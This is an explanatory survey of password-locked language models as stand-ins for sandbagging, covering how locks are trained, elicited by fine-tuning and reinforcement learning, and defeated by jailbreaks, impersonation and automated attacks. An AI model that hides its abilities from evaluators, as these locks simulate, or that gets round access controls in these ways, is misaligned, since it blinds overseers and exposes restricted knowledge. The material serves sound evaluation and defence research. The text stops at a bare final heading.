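# Whether capability restrictions on language models can be circumvented through demonstrations, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

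## What is a capability lock in a language model?

A capability lock is a behaviour that developers train into a language model so that it withholds a skill or knowledge unless the prompt contains a password or another sign of authorisation. The model still has the skill or knowledge. For example, a locked coding model might write working programs for users who type the right phrase and faulty ones for everyone else. Researchers call this a password-locked model.

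A language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on the prompt, which is the text it receives, and on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model picks up most of its knowledge from a very large body of text, followed by fine-tuning, a shorter round that shapes how it responds. Most capability locks come from fine-tuning. A lock that is easy to circumvent is a problem for companies that would like to offer a capability to only some users, but it mostly helps testers, who have to find out before a release how much harm a model could help someone do.

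### Having a capability and showing it

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) knew of no rigorous account of what it means for a model to have a capability, so they gave an informal one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces good responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, where "reasonable" rules out prompts that supply the capability themselves. In their example of translating single words from French to English, it is reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator but not to give it a French–English dictionary, because it then only has to look the words up.

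One successful prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability. Even if many prompts fail, the model may still have the capability, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has tried. A capability counts as hidden from anyone who does not know a prompt that reveals it. For example, a password-locked model's skill may be hidden from an outside auditor but not from the developer who chose the password. Elicitation is any procedure meant to make a model perform as well as it can.

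A language model can have hidden capabilities even if nobody deliberately locked them. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Few such natural cases are known, which is one reason researchers build artificial ones.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a different definition, which counts a capability as present if the model's average score over questions and prompts is significantly above a baseline. A locked model fails this test if the prompts are ordinary ones, because almost none of them contain the password. The same paper separates *latent* capabilities, which prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) can bring out, from *absent* ones, which the model would need training to acquire. A locked skill is latent in this sense. The "some prompt" definition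 seems more useful for questions of misuse, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

### Withholding a capability and removing it

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) sorts safeguards for openly released models into three groups: constraining access to an existing capability, removing it after pretraining, and preventing it from developing. A lock belongs in the first group, though the boundary between the first two groups is less clear than it seems.

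*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a behavioural test to distinguish concealed abilities from erased ones. An ability counts as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. The paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring back some of the erased knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, defines true forgetting much more strictly, as behaving like a model trained from scratch without the material in question. The survey treats this as an open problem and finds that many existing methods suppress the expression of information that remains in the weights. Much of what is called unlearning may therefore be closer to a capability lock that no known prompt, password or trigger can open.

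Keeping the material out of the training data works better than adding safeguards afterward. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of fine-tuning aimed at restoring the missing knowledge, making them more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of the topic during pretraining, and found that the knowledge was even harder to restore. But a model that never learned the material can't provide it to a doctor or a vetted biologist either. A lock makes that access possible, but because the capability remains in the model, someone else might reach it too.

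### Locks that imitate and locks that refuse

There are two kinds of lock, which differ in what an unauthorised user sees. Under an imitation lock, the model answers as a weaker model would, so the user gets a failed attempt that looks honest. For instance, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a coding model with seven billion weights to write programs as poor as those of a model with one billion weights whenever the password was missing.

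A model with a refusal lock openly declines requests that need the locked capability. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to refuse medical questions unless the prompt contained a secret key. In *Locket*, a scheme for locking paid features, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) had the model reply that the user was "not authorized to use the capabilities needed" for the problem.

A tester who sees a refusal knows that the model may still have the skill. But a low score from an imitation lock looks just like a low score from a model that lacks the skill, so the tester could reasonably conclude that the model lacks it.

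### Ways to reach a locked capability, and who can use them

Someone without the password can try prompting, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Each asks for something different from the person trying it.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. A person can reword the request, give the model a role to play, try to guess the password, or use few-shot prompting, which puts a few demonstrations (worked correct answers) into the prompt. This requires only the ability to send text, but there are far too many possible prompts to search through.

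Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model's weights by training it to reproduce demonstrations. Each training step makes the demonstrated answer a little more likely, so SFT needs correct answers to copy. In *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, a talk by one of the lead researchers on password-locked models, Roger (2025) uses safety training to explain why SFT might unlock a capability. A model trained to refuse harmful requests can be very hard to persuade, yet fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples is enough to make it comply. Roger argues that a model has a good deal of control over what it writes but much less over how training updates its weights.

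Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model using scores for its answers, so it doesn't need correct answers to learn from. The model writes many attempts, a test or a judge rates them, training makes the better-rated ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. For code, the judge can be a set of automatic checks. RL is a natural choice when the model may be better at a task than the people examining it, who might recognise a good solution without being able to write one. Its weakness is that it has nothing to reward if the locked model never produces a good attempt.

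Which of these methods a person can use depends on their access to the model. Most people can only send prompts. Some companies also run a fine-tuning service, which trains a copy of the model on examples the customer uploads while the weights stay on the company's servers. Customers can use this for SFT and for simple forms of RL, in which they sample answers, keep the best and upload those as the next batch of training examples. Anyone who has the weights, for example from downloading an openly released model, can train the model in any way and read or alter its internal activity without a provider being able to notice.

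*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar levels of access for outside evaluators. Black-box access means querying the model and reading its outputs. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on one's own data and a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word fragment. White-box access opens the internals fully and lets evaluators set their own training objective. A developer can provide much of this through an interface, without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often get only a few days of black-box access, which limits them to prompting. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats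 at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

As Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, the definition of possession given earlier covers what a user could get out of a model by prompting, but not what fine-tuning could easily bring out. On the defender's side, He and colleagues similarly exclude fine-tuning attacks because they assume customers have no access to the weights. A lock that is adequate for a chat service may therefore be of little use on a model that anyone can download.

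### Why researchers build locks

One purpose is access control. Liu and colleagues argue that blocking medical knowledge for everyone fails the licensed professionals who need it, and that maintaining a separate model for each class of user is a burden. A single model that responds according to each user's credentials would avoid both problems. The protected material can be dangerous knowledge or a premium feature. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one such scheme, trains a model to write out an authorisation check before it answers.

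The other purpose of a lock is to provide a hidden capability that the experimenter knows is there. When fine-tuning raises an ordinary model's score, the training may have uncovered an existing skill or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) is an attempt to define that distinction mathematically. A lock avoids much of the difficulty because the score with the password shows what the model could already do. As Krasheninnikov explained in a short talk, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (2024), the experimenters therefore know what to aim for and whether they achieved it.

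That makes a locked model a convenient model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately give a known flaw so that they can test methods for finding or removing it. The flaw here stands in for sandbagging, which is performing below one's ability on an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team hid sandbagging models among harmless ones for another team to find. The first team used password locks because it had to be able to demonstrate the full performance it was hiding. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still lists locked models among the controlled environments for studying suppressed capabilities.

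It is uncertain how well a locked model represents the kind Roger worries about, which deliberately underperforms and whose best work comes from general reasoning, with no examples of that work in its training data. A locked model has seen correct answers during training, alongside the password. Roger suggests a closer test, which nobody had run at the time of the talk. It would take a model that is good at both mathematics and Welsh, train it to be bad at mathematics in Welsh, and check whether elicitation restores that ability.

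### From a 2023 post to the 2024 paper

The idea goes back to *Password-locked models*, a 2023 post by Fabien Roger at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Roger wanted to know how well capability tests work on models that "aren't trying", and how well a company could hide what its models can do. He predicted that locked models would look weak when prompted, that SFT on good answers would reveal their abilities very quickly, and that RL would reveal them only sometimes.

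Roger checked the RL prediction on small models. In one experiment, the models added up single-digit numbers. In training, they saw correct solutions to sums of two to six numbers with or without the password. For sums of seven to ten numbers, they saw correct solutions only with the password, and without it they saw solutions that left out every number after the sixth. RL without the password barely raised accuracy on the long sums in any of the four models. Roger thought that more training and more skill with RL might have solved this task. In the other experiment, the models had to write glowing product reviews after training on lukewarm ones. RL easily taught them to do this, often by getting them to settle on stock phrases such as "excellent product".

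A reader asked why anyone would train a lock when a few lines of code could check for a password and send each query to a good model or a bad one. One reply was that an inspector with the code and the weights would see the password check, but could not tell that a model had been trained to behave this way. In a 2024 paper, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues applied the same basic design to larger models and harder tasks, including programming and competition mathematics, and trained the locked models to imitate a real weaker model.

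### A backdoor in reverse

A lock is technically close to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when a trigger appears in its input. Liu and colleagues describe their secret key as a backdoor trigger. In the usual backdoor experiment, though, the model behaves well until the trigger appears and then does something harmful. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), the best-known study of this type on language models, tested whether safety training could remove bad behaviour that appeared only with a trigger the trainers did not have. With a password lock, the trigger instead brings out good performance, and anyone without it sees poor performance.

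This makes many defences against backdoors useless here. They often look for the poisoned examples, in the training data or as they come in, and compare them with clean ones. An auditor facing a locked model has no clean examples, because the setting, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, assumes that the auditor lacks even one instance of the model performing at its best. The auditor's job is easier in another respect, because the behaviour that needs to change shows up on ordinary prompts. The auditor can train on those prompts directly and watch the score, whereas someone trying to clean a backdoored model has to change what happens on an input they have never seen, and may be unable to tell whether they succeeded.

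## How is a password-locked model built and tested?

Greenblatt and colleagues lock a model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, training it on good answers to problems that include a password and poor answers to problems that don't. Then they try to get the good answers back without using the password.

### The training set

The answers come from two policies. A policy is a way of producing answers to problems, and here it is usually another language model. The locked model learns to imitate the strong policy when the password is present and the weak policy when it is absent. As a formula, the training set is:

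$$\text{training set} = \{(x,\ \text{weak}(x)) \mid x \in P\}\ \cup\ \{(p\,x\,p,\ \text{strong}(x)) \mid x \in P\}$$

Here *P* is the set of problems, *x* is one of them, and *p* is the password. The terms weak(*x*) and strong(*x*) are the weak and strong policies' answers to *x*. The part before the ∪ sign pairs each problem, without the password, with the weak policy's answer. The part after it puts the password before and after each problem and pairs the result with the strong policy's answer.

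The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The researchers found only very small differences in the scores when they tried other passwords, so the wording seems to matter little, even though this sentence could be read as encouragement to try harder.

The researchers trained the model for eight passes through the problems. At the start of each pass, they drew a fresh answer from each policy for every problem, so each problem appeared in training both with and without the password. Locking a model this way takes little compute, since every run in the study fitted on a single graphics processor. Roger and Greenblatt have released a locked mathematics model and its password for others to experiment with.

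### Where the poor answers come from

The simplest way to train a model to perform poorly without the password is to use wrong answers. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) does this with multiple-choice science questions, training a model to choose correctly when it sees a password and incorrectly otherwise. But a model that is nearly always wrong shows signs of hidden ability, because it has to identify many right answers to avoid them so consistently. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a model trained to fail whenever the prompt suggested a test. It scored 4% on questions of this kind, where guessing would give about 25%.

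Greenblatt and colleagues wanted the locked model to imitate a weaker one, so they took the poor answers from a smaller model, which was Pythia-1B in three of their four main tasks. This also ensures that the locked model's hidden skill is well above the skill it shows without the password.

However, a small model straight from pretraining often makes no real attempt at the task. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it to imitate the strong policy, so it learned the form of a solution without becoming good at finding one. They argue that a real tester can usually write at least some poor demonstrations and train the model on them until it makes an attempt, so a model that just refused or rambled would be an unrealistic test.

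*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* supports training the locked model to imitate a real weaker model. It found that sandbagging models trained this way were harder to detect than those trained on answers written under instructions to underperform.

The researchers also tried the opposite extreme, training the model to produce random text when the password was missing. Their first version, in which every word fragment was equally likely, did not lock the model well. They scored models on the single most likely fragment at each step, so even a slight remaining preference for the right answer was enough to produce it. They fixed this by using one set of random probabilities throughout, which made certain fragments always more likely than others.

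### Training on wrong passwords

In the weak half of the training set, only 20% of the prompts had no password. The other 80% had a wrong password, which the researchers picked from a list of about 40. The list included sentences such as "Swordfish are the best fish," chess moves, random identification codes and scraps of text from a small language model. A few of the wrong passwords were fairly close in meaning to the real one, such as "Be careful when reading these questions."

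Without these decoys, the two halves would differ only by an extra sentence around the problem. The model could then learn to answer well whenever there is any extra sentence, and anyone could unlock it by typing one. The decoys make that rule fail during training, so the model has to learn to recognise the password itself. In a check on the mathematics task, the score stayed low when prompts contained wrong passwords from the list.

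Some locks are less selective. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested a differently built password lock on harmful behaviour and found that altered spellings of the password, and some wrong passwords, also opened it. With these inputs, the locked model's danger score was 0.14 to 0.55 higher than the original model's.

### Four tasks and four sets of problems

The main experiments cover writing code, solving competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. This table lists what the experiments used for each task.

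| Task | Problems | Model to be locked | Weak policy based on | Strong policy | Demonstrations for elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | The same base model, fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions | GPT-4's solutions |
| MATH | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | The same base model, unchanged | GPT-4's solutions |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | The same base model after SFT and a form of RL | Reference critiques by GPT-4 |
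| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The correct answers | The correct answers |

For three of the tasks, the demonstrations deliberately come from a different source than the strong policy. A tester who suspects a hidden skill may be able to find or write good answers, but has no samples of the locked model's best output and doesn't know which style of answer the model could copy most easily.

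Code and mathematics have clear right answers. A program passes if its output matches the expected output on every test within half a second. The researchers kept only coding problems that GPT-4 could solve, which removed unsolvable ones and guaranteed a working demonstration for each.

Critiques are harder to score. GPT-4 added a mistake to each of its own working programs and explained it. The locked model then had to explain the same mistake, and its critique counted as valid if it was close enough in meaning to GPT-4's. Another model measured the similarity, and the researchers set the threshold by labelling 50 critiques by hand. They call the method imperfect, so small differences in score probably mean less on this task than on the others.

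For MMLU, every prompt included one example question with its correct answer. The model therefore learned to answer poorly without the password even when the prompt contained a correct example.

The researchers divided each task's problems into four sets:

- 10% to train the weak policy
- 40% to lock the model
- 30% for elicitation
- 20% to measure the result

For MATH, that makes 1,250, 5,000, 3,750 and 2,500 problems. The locking and elicitation problems need to be separate because the locked model was already trained on good answers to the locking problems. If the tester reused those, the training might bring back memorised solutions instead of a general skill. None of the training uses the final 20%.

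The elicitation problems are also used to train the strong policy on tasks where it needs training. Locking doesn't use them directly, because it starts again from the base model and trains on the strong policy's answers to other problems.

### The two reference lines

Before any elicitation, the researchers test the locked model on the final set of problems, once without the password and once with it. Each score is the percentage of problems the model gets right in a single attempt, averaged over three training runs. An unsuspecting tester would see the score without the password, while the score with it measures what the model can already do. The two scores appear in the charts as horizontal lines, and a successful method should raise the model's score from the lower line to the upper one.

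The gap between scores with and without the password also shows whether the lock works. When Greenblatt and colleagues gave each subject area its own password, the gap narrowed because the models did better without the right password and worse with it, especially when the areas were hard to tell apart. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* required its password-locked models to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. The difference had to be statistically significant on 100 samples, and the password could not hint at how to solve the task.

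Researchers can build a lock that has no password score to serve as an upper baseline. In one variation, the model learned to solve problems well in English and poorly in Spanish with a different mathematical notation. It had never seen a good solution in the Spanish format, so the researchers could see whether elicitation helped but could not directly measure how much ability was left to recover.

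The tester never uses the password during elicitation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* points out that an evaluator who knows the password can type it in and doesn't need elicitation. The study needed a sample of the model behaving honestly to compare with its sandbagging. It got a rough substitute by writing the beginning of the model's response, which restored part of the hidden skill.

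Some other experiments do use the password. Le and colleagues record a model's internal activity with the password present, then use the record to alter that activity when the password is absent. This is a good way to learn how a lock works, but it is weaker evidence about what an outside tester could do. Le and colleagues suggest, however, that a few examples of honest behaviour could replace the password.

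### The share of the gap recovered

The two lines make it possible to express the result of elicitation as a single number:

$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score after elicitation} - \text{score without password}}{\text{score with password} - \text{score without password}}$$

Suppose a locked model solves 50% of the problems with the password and 10% without it. After elicitation, the model solves 44% without the password. Elicitation has recovered 34 of the 40 percentage points in the gap, so the share recovered is 34 / 40, or 85%. A share of 0% means that the score without the password did not change, and 100% means that it rose to the original score with the password.

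Tan and colleagues use this formula for password-locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues mostly plot the plain scores beside the two lines. The measure resembles one from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studies whether a weak model can usefully supervise the training of a stronger one. In that study, the lower line is the weak supervisor's own score, and the upper line is the strong model's score after fine-tuning on correct answers. That fine-tuning could itself teach the model something. With a password-locked model, the upper line comes from the same model before the tester has changed anything, so it better measures the capability the model already had.

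The percentage can mislead when the gap is small. If a model scores 10% without the password and 15% with it, a chance rise of two points looks like a 40% recovery. The percentage can also exceed 100%, either by chance or because training taught the model something new. Le and colleagues, for example, report recoveries of 94% to 101% on eleven models.

The formula compares average scores, so a share of 85% doesn't mean that the model can now solve 85% of the problems it previously solved only with the password. It may have learned to solve some problems that it couldn't solve even with the password, while still failing on others that it could. For decisions about safety, the plain score probably matters more than the share, because a model that scores 44% on a dangerous task is a concern regardless of how much of its ability is still locked.

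### What the password can prove

If fine-tuning raises an ordinary model's score from 10% to 44%, the tester can't tell whether the model already had the skill or how much more there is to find. If the score stays at 10%, the model may lack the skill or the method may be poor.

The experimenter knows that a locked model was capable of scoring 50% from the start. If its score stays at 10%, elicitation has definitely failed, and if it reaches 44%, elicitation has fallen six percentage points short.

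The model's performance with the password shows that it had the skill before elicitation, but the elicitation training might still have taught the skill afresh instead of uncovering it. A handful of solved problems is very unlikely to teach competition mathematics to a model that can't do it, so a large gain from so few is strong evidence that the training uncovered an existing skill.

Proving that a skill is absent is much harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also required harmless models that were not hiding anything. Fine-tuning had made two of these about ten points worse at a hacking task, and nobody could show that they had lost the skill rather than withholding it under some condition. The organisers excluded that task for both models and allowed harmless models to lose at most five points on the remaining tasks.

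Working on a locked model is also a minimum requirement for an elicitation method. In *Password-locked models*, Roger argues that if a method fails on a locked model, a capable deceptive model could defeat it too. But he thinks success on a locked model is unlikely to guarantee success on a deceptive one, since a deceptive model can probably sandbag harder.

The design probably makes elicitation easier than it would be in practice, partly because the locked model has practised giving good answers. Its poor answers also come from a model that was itself imitating the strong policy, so RL has some partly good attempts to build on. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest ways to make the test harder, such as hiding a skill that emerges only when the model combines several simpler behaviours from its training.

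### When elicitation fails

When a method fails to unlock a model, the cause is either a strong lock or a weak method. Greenblatt and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study, since every result depends on both. One failed attempt doesn't show which explanation is right, but researchers can find out by trying other methods on the same lock or the same method on other locks.

In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues reported that steering, which nudges a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, failed to recover the hidden skills of their password-locked models. Le and colleagues took three of the same models and set the activity to the level it has when the password is present. This recovered 99% and 94% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on two of them and 44% on the third. For at least the first two, the earlier failure is better evidence of the method's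 limits than of the lock's strength.

The same technique then failed on models with an extra protection called circuit breaking, which is further training that makes a model's internal activity, as well as its answers, different when the password is missing. Circuit breaking protects only against particular methods, however, because Tan and colleagues unlocked circuit-broken models with another technique, which feeds the model a stored internal record of the password.

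The choice of demonstrations can also limit how much performance fine-tuning recovers. On the critique task, SFT on GPT-4's critiques left the model well below the score it gets with the password, while SFT on the strong policy's own critiques brought it very close to that score. The lock was the same in both cases, so the shortfall with GPT-4's critiques came from the demonstrations.

Small choices in training can also affect how easily a lock is weakened. For MMLU, Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the model to match another model's probabilities for each possible answer. This lock weakened much more easily, even under fine-tuning on the weak policy's poor answers, so they switched to training on the correct answers alone. They made no special effort to protect any of their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. They therefore consider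 these models a poor test of prompting methods, because a jailbreak that worked on one might only show that the lock was weak.

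## Can prompts get round an input-level lock?

Prompts can get round many locks that check for authorisation in the prompt. In one broad test, the most successful attack got password-locked models to respond without refusing 68% to 97% of the time, without using the password. Some other designs resisted nearly every attack their own developers tried.

Most of the locks discussed here are input-level access controls, meaning the model itself determines what to release based on a credential or role stated in its input. In some schemes, the user types a secret. In others, the provider's software looks up the user and writes a role or list of permissions into the prompt. Either way, the model receives the authorisation and the user's request as one stream of text, and only its training makes it treat them differently.

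### Secrets that the user types

Tang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Your Model*, protected a model with a key prompt, a secret text that authorised users include with their requests. They report that the protection barely affects the model's normal performance, and that attempts to bypass it make the model work worse. But as He and colleagues point out, this work assumes the attacker has access to the weights, so it is little help in judging what someone could do by prompting alone.

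*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) addresses leaked API keys. A company that fine-tunes a model through a provider's service receives an API key, a code that lets its software send queries to the model. Anyone who obtains the key can use the model too. Su and colleagues therefore added the wake phrase "Hey! SylphicMind!" to the start of 90% of the training questions and kept the correct answers. They left the other 10% of questions unchanged and replaced the answers with "Sorry, I don't know." The resulting refusal lock covers everything the company fine-tuned the model to do, which in these tests was answering exam questions and holding medical conversations.

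Without the phrase, six open models answered fewer than 5% of the questions in most tests, although one answered 14% of Chinese exam questions. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers locked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, answered 1% of multiple-choice questions but 19% of medical ones. These figures seem to count any response other than a refusal as an answer, since the unprotected models score 100% despite getting many questions wrong.

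Su and colleagues attacked the lock by guessing the wake word. They locked one model with an ordinary word, "Vivid", and another with an invented name, "SylphicMind". This table shows how often other words opened each lock.

| Real wake word | Guess | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid | Bright, Lively or Vibrant | 99.8% to 100% |
| Vivid | Spark | 33% |
| Vivid | Echo | 17% |
| Vivid | Random characters | 4% |
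| SylphicMind | EtherealMind | 99.8% |
| SylphicMind | AiryIntellect or SpiritConsciousness | 0.2% |
| SylphicMind | Spark, Echo or random characters | 0% |

These failures probably occurred because the training data contained no wrong wake words, so the model was not trained to reject near misses. Greenblatt and colleagues used decoy passwords, which are meant to prevent this. Su and colleagues recommend invented names as wake words, and add that many guesses would produce a suspicious number of refusals. Invented names look safer, but the evidence is limited to three variants of a single name, one of which unlocked the model.

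SudoLM, the scheme by Liu and colleagues, uses a secret that is much harder to guess. The key is a string of ten word fragments drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. It goes in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the user's message. Instead of only giving the model answers to copy, the researchers used preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

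$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,g(\text{preferred}) - g(\text{rejected})\,]\bigr), \qquad g(y) = \log p_{\text{new}}(y) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y)$$

Here *p*<sub>new</sub>(*y*) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response *y*, given the prompt, and *p*<sub>old</sub>(*y*) is the probability that a frozen copy from before training assigns to it. The difference *g*(*y*) measures how much more likely training has made that response. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. When a question about locked material comes with the key, the preferred response is a full answer and the rejected one is a refusal. Without the key, the preference is reversed.

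Liu and colleagues locked medical knowledge in one experiment and facts about 20 invented authors in another. The medical lock was nearly perfect on ordinary questions: the Llama-3 version made the wrong decision on 0.2% of the test. The lock on the invented authors was weaker than the headline scores suggest, even though nobody was attacking the models in this test. The published accuracy, precision and recall fit a test with 4,000 questions that the model should have answered and 400 that it should have refused. If those were the numbers, the Llama-2 7B version answered about 69 of the 400 (17%) without the key, the Llama-3 version about 43 (11%), and the larger Llama-2 13B version only about five.

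The only attack in the study was guessing the key. The researchers tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 fragments allows about 10<sup>45</sup> possible keys of ten fragments, so thirty random guesses had no realistic chance of finding the right one. The test shows that these models don't unlock for any string of gibberish, which is a weakness of some locks. It doesn't show whether someone could prompt the model to answer without a key.

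### Roles and permissions that the provider adds

A company that already knows who its users are can restrict a model by role instead of having them type a secret. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) invented two companies with 20 roles each and trained models to answer a request only if the user's role permits it. A script adds a line stating the user's role before every request. Users can't edit this line, but they can write a false one after it.

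The models made many mistakes even when nobody was trying to trick them. Those that wrote full answers granted 24% to 34% of the requests they should have refused on one dataset, and 30% to 50% on the other. Models that output only an access decision did somewhat better, wrongly granting 20% to 34%. Nearly all the models were good at rejecting roles that did not exist in the company. They had more trouble with real roles that lacked the necessary permission. The answer-writing models refused these only 50% to 76% of the time. When the researchers corrupted the role, for example by writing "01.02" instead of "1.2", the same models refused 40% to 67% of requests.

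The attacks put misleading text before the request. The user claimed to be the chief executive, added a line stating a false position or told the model to disregard policy. A three-billion-parameter Llama model that decided whether to grant access handled 70% of these prompts correctly. Training on similar prompts raised this to 87%, but about one in eight still got through.

In a separate experiment, Almheiri and colleagues trained the same model to refuse certain topics, such as weapons, no matter who asked. It refused more than 99% of these requests. A ban that applies to everyone seems much easier to learn than one that depends on the user, perhaps because the model only has to recognise the topic. The correct response is the same whoever the user claims to be. A lock lacks this advantage because it has to let some users through.

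*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), also tests impersonation. The test used an imaginary company with five departments, each entitled to different answers. Users who pretended to have another role succeeded about 90% of the time when the prompt contained no access rules, and 28% to 31% of the time when the rules were in the system prompt.

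Zhang and colleagues reduced it further, to between 8% and 10%, by acting on the model's internal activity. They recorded the typical activity for each department's requests. For each new request, their software moves the activity towards the pattern for the user's department and away from the others, or blocks the request if the activity is too far from that pattern. The software takes the department from the user's account, so a false claim in the prompt doesn't change which pattern it uses. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained version of this idea and reports that restricted information leaked in 0% to 2.5% of test cases.

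In Chain-of-Authorization, a method from Li and colleagues, the provider puts the user's permission labels in the system prompt, and the model writes out an access decision before answering. It states which permission the request needs, which permissions the user has and whether they match. The training examples cover users with the right permission, users with the wrong one and members of the public with none. The researchers used this method to restrict access to several things, including hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, particular documents, and actions on a mobile phone.

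The lock on hazardous knowledge was tested against eight attacks. Two were hand-written prompts that forced a certain opening or style of response. Five used persuasion, such as appeals to logic or to an expert's endorsement, which GPT-4o wrote separately for each question. The last, PAIR, used a model to repeatedly rewrite the prompt based on the locked model's replies. Users with the wrong permission succeeded at most 0.27% of the time on any of the three models. Users with no permission did no better on the two larger models. On the smallest, which has 1.7 billion weights, they succeeded 6.5% of the time with no attack and 9.1% with the best attack, so the lock's ordinary errors accounted for most of their successes.

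These are strong results, but two of the comparisons are hard to interpret. The paper also reports very high attack rates against a version of SudoLM that used permission labels instead of a secret key. Before any attack, that version already answered 79% to 100% of the questions from users with the wrong permission, so its failure is poor evidence about SudoLM with a key. PAIR succeeded against the smallest of these comparison models 6% of the time, while simply asking the question succeeded 100% of the time, which suggests that the two numbers measure different things.

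Another experiment tested whether the written check controls the answer. When the researchers inserted a false finding that the user lacked permission, the model went from never refusing to always refusing. The researchers did not test inserting a false approval, which would be more useful to an attacker and might be done, for instance, by writing the start of the model's response.

### Automated attacks on password locks

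Of the access-control studies here, the one by He and colleagues has the most thorough test of password locks against prompts. They were interested in selling features such as mathematics or coding separately, so that a customer pays to unlock each one. They set four requirements for a lock that could support this:

- It should refuse every request for a feature the customer has not bought.
- It should leave the model's other abilities as good as before.
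- It should withstand adversarial prompts and the misuse of credentials.
- It should work for many features and many customers at once.

He and colleagues assessed four earlier locks, by Greenblatt, Su, Tang and Hofstätter, each with colleagues. They judged that all four met the first requirement and none met the second or the fourth. Only Hofstätter's, which adds circuit breaking, withstood adversarial prompts, and none prevented people from sharing a password. The comparison is a little unfair to Greenblatt and colleagues, whose locks were only a test bed for elicitation, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

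To measure resistance, He and colleagues built their own password locks. They followed the training method of the 2024 study, but trained the models to refuse instead of giving poor answers. They built nine locks across three models, each restricting mathematics, database queries, summarisation or general knowledge. They assumed that the attacker had a private copy of the locked model to practise on, which most users would not have, so the results are closer to a worst case than to everyday use.

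Simple jailbreaks, such as presenting the question as an emergency, failed, but the four more elaborate attacks worked. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the nine locks, alongside the results for Locket, the researchers' own design.

| Attack | How it works | Password lock | Locket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | Puts two, four or eight worked examples before the question | 12% to 92% | 0% to 2% |
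| GCG | Searches for a string of characters that makes the model begin its response by agreeing | 25% to 87% | 1% to 3% |
| TAP | A second model writes many candidate prompts and develops the promising ones | 55% to 94% | 2% to 3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | A second model tries out strategies and keeps those that work | 68% to 97% | 3% to 5% |

An attack counted as successful if the response contained no typical words of refusal, such as "sorry" or "unable", even if the answer was wrong. These numbers therefore probably overstate how much of the locked skill an attacker would get. They also can't be applied directly to an imitation lock, where the model doesn't refuse and an attacker has to get a better answer out of it.

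The password locks also damaged other skills. Locking mathematics in a Llama-3 model reduced its score on database queries from 0.88 to 0.01 and its general knowledge score from 0.67 to 0.06. The refusals had apparently spread well beyond mathematics, although the model's summarisation score fell only from 0.32 to 0.26. In DeepSeek's mathematics model, adding a second lock nearly undid the first. The model scored 0 on mathematics without the password when mathematics was the only locked feature, but locking database queries as well raised that score to 0.35, close to the unlocked model's 0.40. Adding circuit breaking did not prevent this.

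### Guessed and shared passwords

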